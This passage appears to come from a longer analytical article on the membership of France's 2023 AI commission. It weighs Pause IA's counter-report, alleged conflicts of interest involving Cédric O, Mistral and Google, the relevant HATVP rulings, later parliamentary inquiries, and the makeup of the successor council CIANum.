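Critics objected to the commission's members as well as to its report. Pause IA, which wants to pause the most dangerous AI development, made the fullest case in a counter-report that took volunteers about 400 hours. Fourteen experts and five associations backed the document, though some supported only parts of it and none endorsed its recommendations. Their backing suggests that people outside the group took its criticisms seriously, but it doesn't show support for a pause.

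Pause IA wants to slow AI down, and the government had asked the commission how to put France at the forefront of the technology. The group would probably have disliked the answer whoever had written it. But most of its claims about the commission's members are matters of fact and fairly easy to check.

### Who counts as industry

The counter-report classes nine of the fifteen members as industry, four as academics and two as civil society. The two from civil society must be Salis-Madinier, the trade unionist, and Tisné. The academics would be Aghion, Bensamoun, Ryl and Varoquaux, which leaves Babinet, Barral, Boujemaa, Bouverot, Charlès, Julia, Le Cun, Mensch and O as the industry members.

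Some of these labels are debatable. The government did not list industry posts for Bouverot and Babinet, so Pause IA presumably went by their business careers. But Varoquaux, who has also co-founded companies, is labeled an academic. Industry had about seven members based on the posts in the government's announcement, or at least ten if everyone with a business background counts.

The number of industry members matters because the recommendations represented only a "majority consensus". Nine industry members, but not seven, could in theory have outvoted everyone else. It is hard to imagine them voting as a bloc, though. Decathlon is a sports retailer, Dassault Systèmes makes design software, and even the AI companies had different interests in open models.

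It is probably more useful to count only the members who worked for, or owned part of, a company that develops large general-purpose models. There were four: Barral at Google, Le Cun at Meta, and Mensch and O at Mistral. Mistral was a few months old when Borne appointed the commission, and it had links to two of the fifteen members, one more than Google.

The counter-report's annex also carelessly lists two of the rapporteurs as members, but this doesn't affect the count by sector, which adds up to fifteen.

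Pause IA also complained that none of the fifteen members worked on AI safety. This seems right, though Boujemaa, who handled digital trust at Decathlon and co-chaired the OECD's group of AI experts, perhaps came closest. The government could have addressed the complaint by appointing a safety researcher, without removing any company employees. A commission made up entirely of professors might have had the same gap.

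### The four alleged conflicts of interest

The counter-report accuses the same four people of conflicts of interest, but its cases against them are not equally strong. It cites statements or conduct by Le Cun, Mensch and O as well as their companies, but its case against Barral rests only on her employer and Google's lobbying.

Barral could still have had a conflict of interest. A French law of 2013 defines one as a situation in which another interest could influence, or appear to influence, the "independent, impartial and objective" exercise of a public function. The Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), which oversees the interests and later jobs of public officials, applies this definition to former ministers. It is not clear that the law bound the commission's members, but by its standard a Google director who helps advise the state on competition in cloud computing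 has at least an apparent conflict, however well she behaves. Because the same would be true of any Google employee in her seat, this is an objection to her appointment and very weak evidence about her conduct on the commission.

The four also had different amounts to gain. The second of the commission's seven priorities, as Bouverot presented them to parliament, was to invest heavily in digital companies and in transforming French business, through a fund called "France et IA", according to the Assemblée nationale's transcript. The state was already putting money into Mistral. Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* reported that the Banque publique d'investissement, the French public investment bank, took part in the company's first two funding rounds and kept the amounts confidential.

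A new public fund for French AI companies could plausibly have invested in Mistral, which gave Mensch and O a possible financial interest in one of the commission's main recommendations. There is no public evidence that either man argued for the fund, and there were good economic reasons to propose one. Still, if members should have recused themselves from any subject, it was this one. Google would have benefited only indirectly, for instance if the startups spent the money on its cloud services.

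### Cédric O's move from government to Mistral

Cédric O has the best-documented conflict of interest. He was secretary of state for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022, with a gap of a few weeks in 2020. For three years after leaving office, a French minister needs the HATVP's opinion before taking paid work in a company.

O asked to set up a consultancy, and HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) approved the request with conditions. He could not work for, advise or invest in any private company that he had supervised, contracted with or taken certain decisions about as a minister in the previous three years. He could not lobby or work for the ministries in charge of the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs until May 2025. He also could not lobby ministers who had served alongside him, or former advisers who still held public posts, for three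 years after they stopped working together.

The prohibition in this decision covered only companies O had dealt with as a minister. The HATVP also advised him to be especially careful about digital companies, and suggested that he consult it before taking one as a client or buying a stake. The counter-report overstates the decision by describing it as a ban on holding shares in technology companies.

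The authority once barred O from joining the board of Atos, a French digital services group that had received state subsidies in January, July and November 2021 for quantum computing, 5G networks and cloud computing. O's office had advised on the funding and represented the economy and finance ministry at meetings about it. In HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022), the authority found a substantial risk that he would commit a criminal offence by joining.

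The ban on investing did not apply to Mistral, because the company did not exist while O was in government and he could not have regulated or subsidised it. He became a co-founder and shareholder in April 2023, through his consultancy Nopeunteo, and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. These dates come from Philippe Latombe, a deputy who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence, and O did not dispute them when Latombe put them to him.

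It is less clear whether O should have gone back to the HATVP first. The HATVP required a new request for any new professional activity, but only suggested one for a new digital client or investment. His stake in Mistral, held through a consultancy the HATVP had already approved, could arguably count as either. O made new requests when he wanted to join company boards. The HATVP appears not to have published an opinion on Mistral.

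The lobbying conditions applied to O's work for Mistral, and they make his appointment to the commission look strange. Borne had been a minister at the same time as O, so O could not lobby her for a client until May 2025. In September 2023 she appointed him to advise her on AI while he was Mistral's public affairs adviser. This probably did not break the conditions, since they covered only his private work and he joined the commission in a personal capacity. But as a member he could make arguments to her that he was not allowed to make for Mistral, and nobody present could easily have told which role he was speaking in.

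The government's announcement linked only Mensch to Mistral, so a reader of the official list would have missed O's connection to the company. The connection was not a secret, since a short biography from the PRAIRIE Institute called O a "non-executive co-founder" of Mistral and a member of the national committee on AI.

O took on another industry role while the commission was sitting. Three weeks after his appointment, he asked to join the board of Artefact, a data and AI consultancy. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) approved the request, again with limits on lobbying. It addressed only his past work as a minister and did not mention that he was then advising the prime minister on AI.

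### The Senate challenge and the inquiries

Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly raised the case on 20 December 2023, at the weekly questions to the government. The Sénat's summary record (2023) lists the exchange under O's name and his membership of the committee. She said O and Mistral had influenced the French position on the EU's AI Act to weaken the Act. According to *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023), PYMNTS's summary of Euractiv's reporting, she also cited press reports of O's "spectacular enrichment" from Mistral and said the affair had caused shock within the committee.

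Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, replied that the HATVP was responsible for making sure former ministers had no conflicts of interest. He said the government had listened to everyone and been guided only by the general interest. He was right about the HATVP's responsibility, but that did not answer the question about the commission. As the Artefact decision shows, the authority compared O's new jobs with his old ministry, so his seat on the commission was outside that comparison.

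Morin-Desailly's claim about influence is harder to assess. O and Mistral both publicly opposed parts of the Act, but the government may have agreed with them for its own reasons. Her remark about shock inside the committee would be stronger evidence if a member had confirmed it, but none seems to have done so publicly.

In June 2024, *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024), an article on the news site Electron Libre, reported that the authority had confirmed opening a file on O. The outcome does not appear to be public. Three months later, the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) allowed him to run a new education company and own 49.5% of it. This decision did not clear him over Mistral, because the authority's opinions apply only to the activity a former minister describes in the request.

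Latombe raised the case in February 2026, without naming O, when deputies questioned Jean Maïa about his reappointment as president of the HATVP. He described a former digital minister who had become a shareholder in a well-known French AI company and lobbied the European institutions for it. The 2022 conditions did not cover those institutions. Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its conditions, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026). The HATVP attaches conditions to 75% of the moves it examines and forbids fewer than 10%, so most of its work depends on people following those conditions. Maïa said a new inspection plan would help.

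O gave his own account under oath on 13 May 2026, to the inquiry that Latombe chaired. Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy leading the questions, suggested that his view of the AI Act had changed as he moved from government to Mistral, and said people speak differently for a state and for a company. O answered that his positions had not changed "one iota" and offered to send her quotations to prove it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026).

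He said the original Act was balanced and the trouble began in September 2023, when negotiators added rules for large models. He objected that these rules depended on the computing power used to train a model, regardless of its use, so the same threshold would apply to a model for studying clouds and one for recommending cat videos. He preferred strict rules for risky uses and for companies with very many users. He also regretted the delay to the Act's rules on high-risk uses, including products for children, although those rules would be bad for his own education business.

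That last remark is decent evidence that O's views are more than a defence of his investments. His consistency is a weaker defence, because a person can sincerely hold an opinion for years and still have a conflict of interest once he acquires shares that make it profitable. Nobody at the hearing asked O about the commission or the value of his stake in Mistral.

### Declarations and recusal

Latombe had begun that hearing, which lasted about an hour, by asking O to declare any public or private interest that might influence his answers. There is no public sign that the commission's members had to make such a declaration, although they sat for six months.

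The two chairs did not mention any such rule when they presented the report to parliament. There seem to be no published declarations of interests by the members, and no record of anyone withdrawing from a discussion. The members may have told each other about their interests in private, or stayed out of certain debates by informal agreement. If they did, the commission could easily have answered its critics by saying so.

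A public declaration would have been useful in itself for O, but it would have changed little in Barral's case, because the government had already published her employer's name. A recusal rule would have mattered more for her. The commission could, for example, have asked her to sit out the discussion of cloud competition but let her take part in those on health care and research.

### The case for appointing people from companies

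Bouverot defended including technology-company employees by saying that most innovation in AI happens in companies. This was true of the largest language models in 2023, when few universities could afford the computing power to train one. Without anyone from industry, the commission would have had to advise on systems that none of its members had helped to build.

Commission members could object whenever a colleague got a technical point wrong, which they could not have done as witnesses at a single hearing. This is a good argument for giving seats to working researchers such as Barral, Le Cun and Varoquaux, even though companies could have given evidence without seats and Google would surely have accepted an invitation to do so. The argument is much weaker for O, whose expertise was in policy and business, although his experience of negotiating European digital law was useful too.

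The commission's claim of independence does not help the defence much, because it did not claim to be independent of companies. The conduct of its chairs is stronger evidence. Aghion told parliament that the rise of the American technology giants had eventually held back growth by keeping innovative companies out of the market. He warned that the same could happen with AI unless competition policy changed. Two of those giants had employees on the commission, which evidently did not stop him from saying this.

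Members can also acquire new interests after they are appointed. O told the inquiry in 2026 that Le Cun had founded a company about a month earlier and raised €1 billion for it within weeks. Even if the commission had excluded everyone employed by a technology company in 2023, it could still have included future founders, and an academic who hopes to start a company also has an interest in public investment.

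### The successor council

In September 2025, the government appointed the members of CIANum, the newer advisory council on AI and digital technology. Besides two co-chairs, the council has fifteen members. When the government set it up, it reserved four of these seats for parliamentarians, two from each chamber, and three for representatives of public advisory bodies on economics, social affairs and digital ethics. The other eight members are experts from business, universities, the public sector or civil society, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *The AI and Digital Council*. All serve unpaid for two years, renewable once.

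The government therefore could not simply fill seven of the seventeen seats with company employees chosen for their expertise. Patrick Chaize, a senator who had already worked on parliament's own study of AI, holds one of these seats. The 2023 commission had no serving parliamentarians. But the two co-chairs and eight experts make up a majority, and the published rules do not limit how many of them may come from industry.

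Bouverot is again a co-chair, this time of the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, with Guillaume Poupard. Its published directory lists all seventeen people on the council but not their employers, which is less than the government disclosed about Barral in 2023. Some of them have close ties to AI companies. François Chollet spent years at Google before co-founding the AI company Ndea, and Gabriel Hubert co-founded Dust, which sells AI agents to businesses. The council's description of its rules does not mention declarations of interest or recusal, and the council reserves no seat for a specialist in AI safety.
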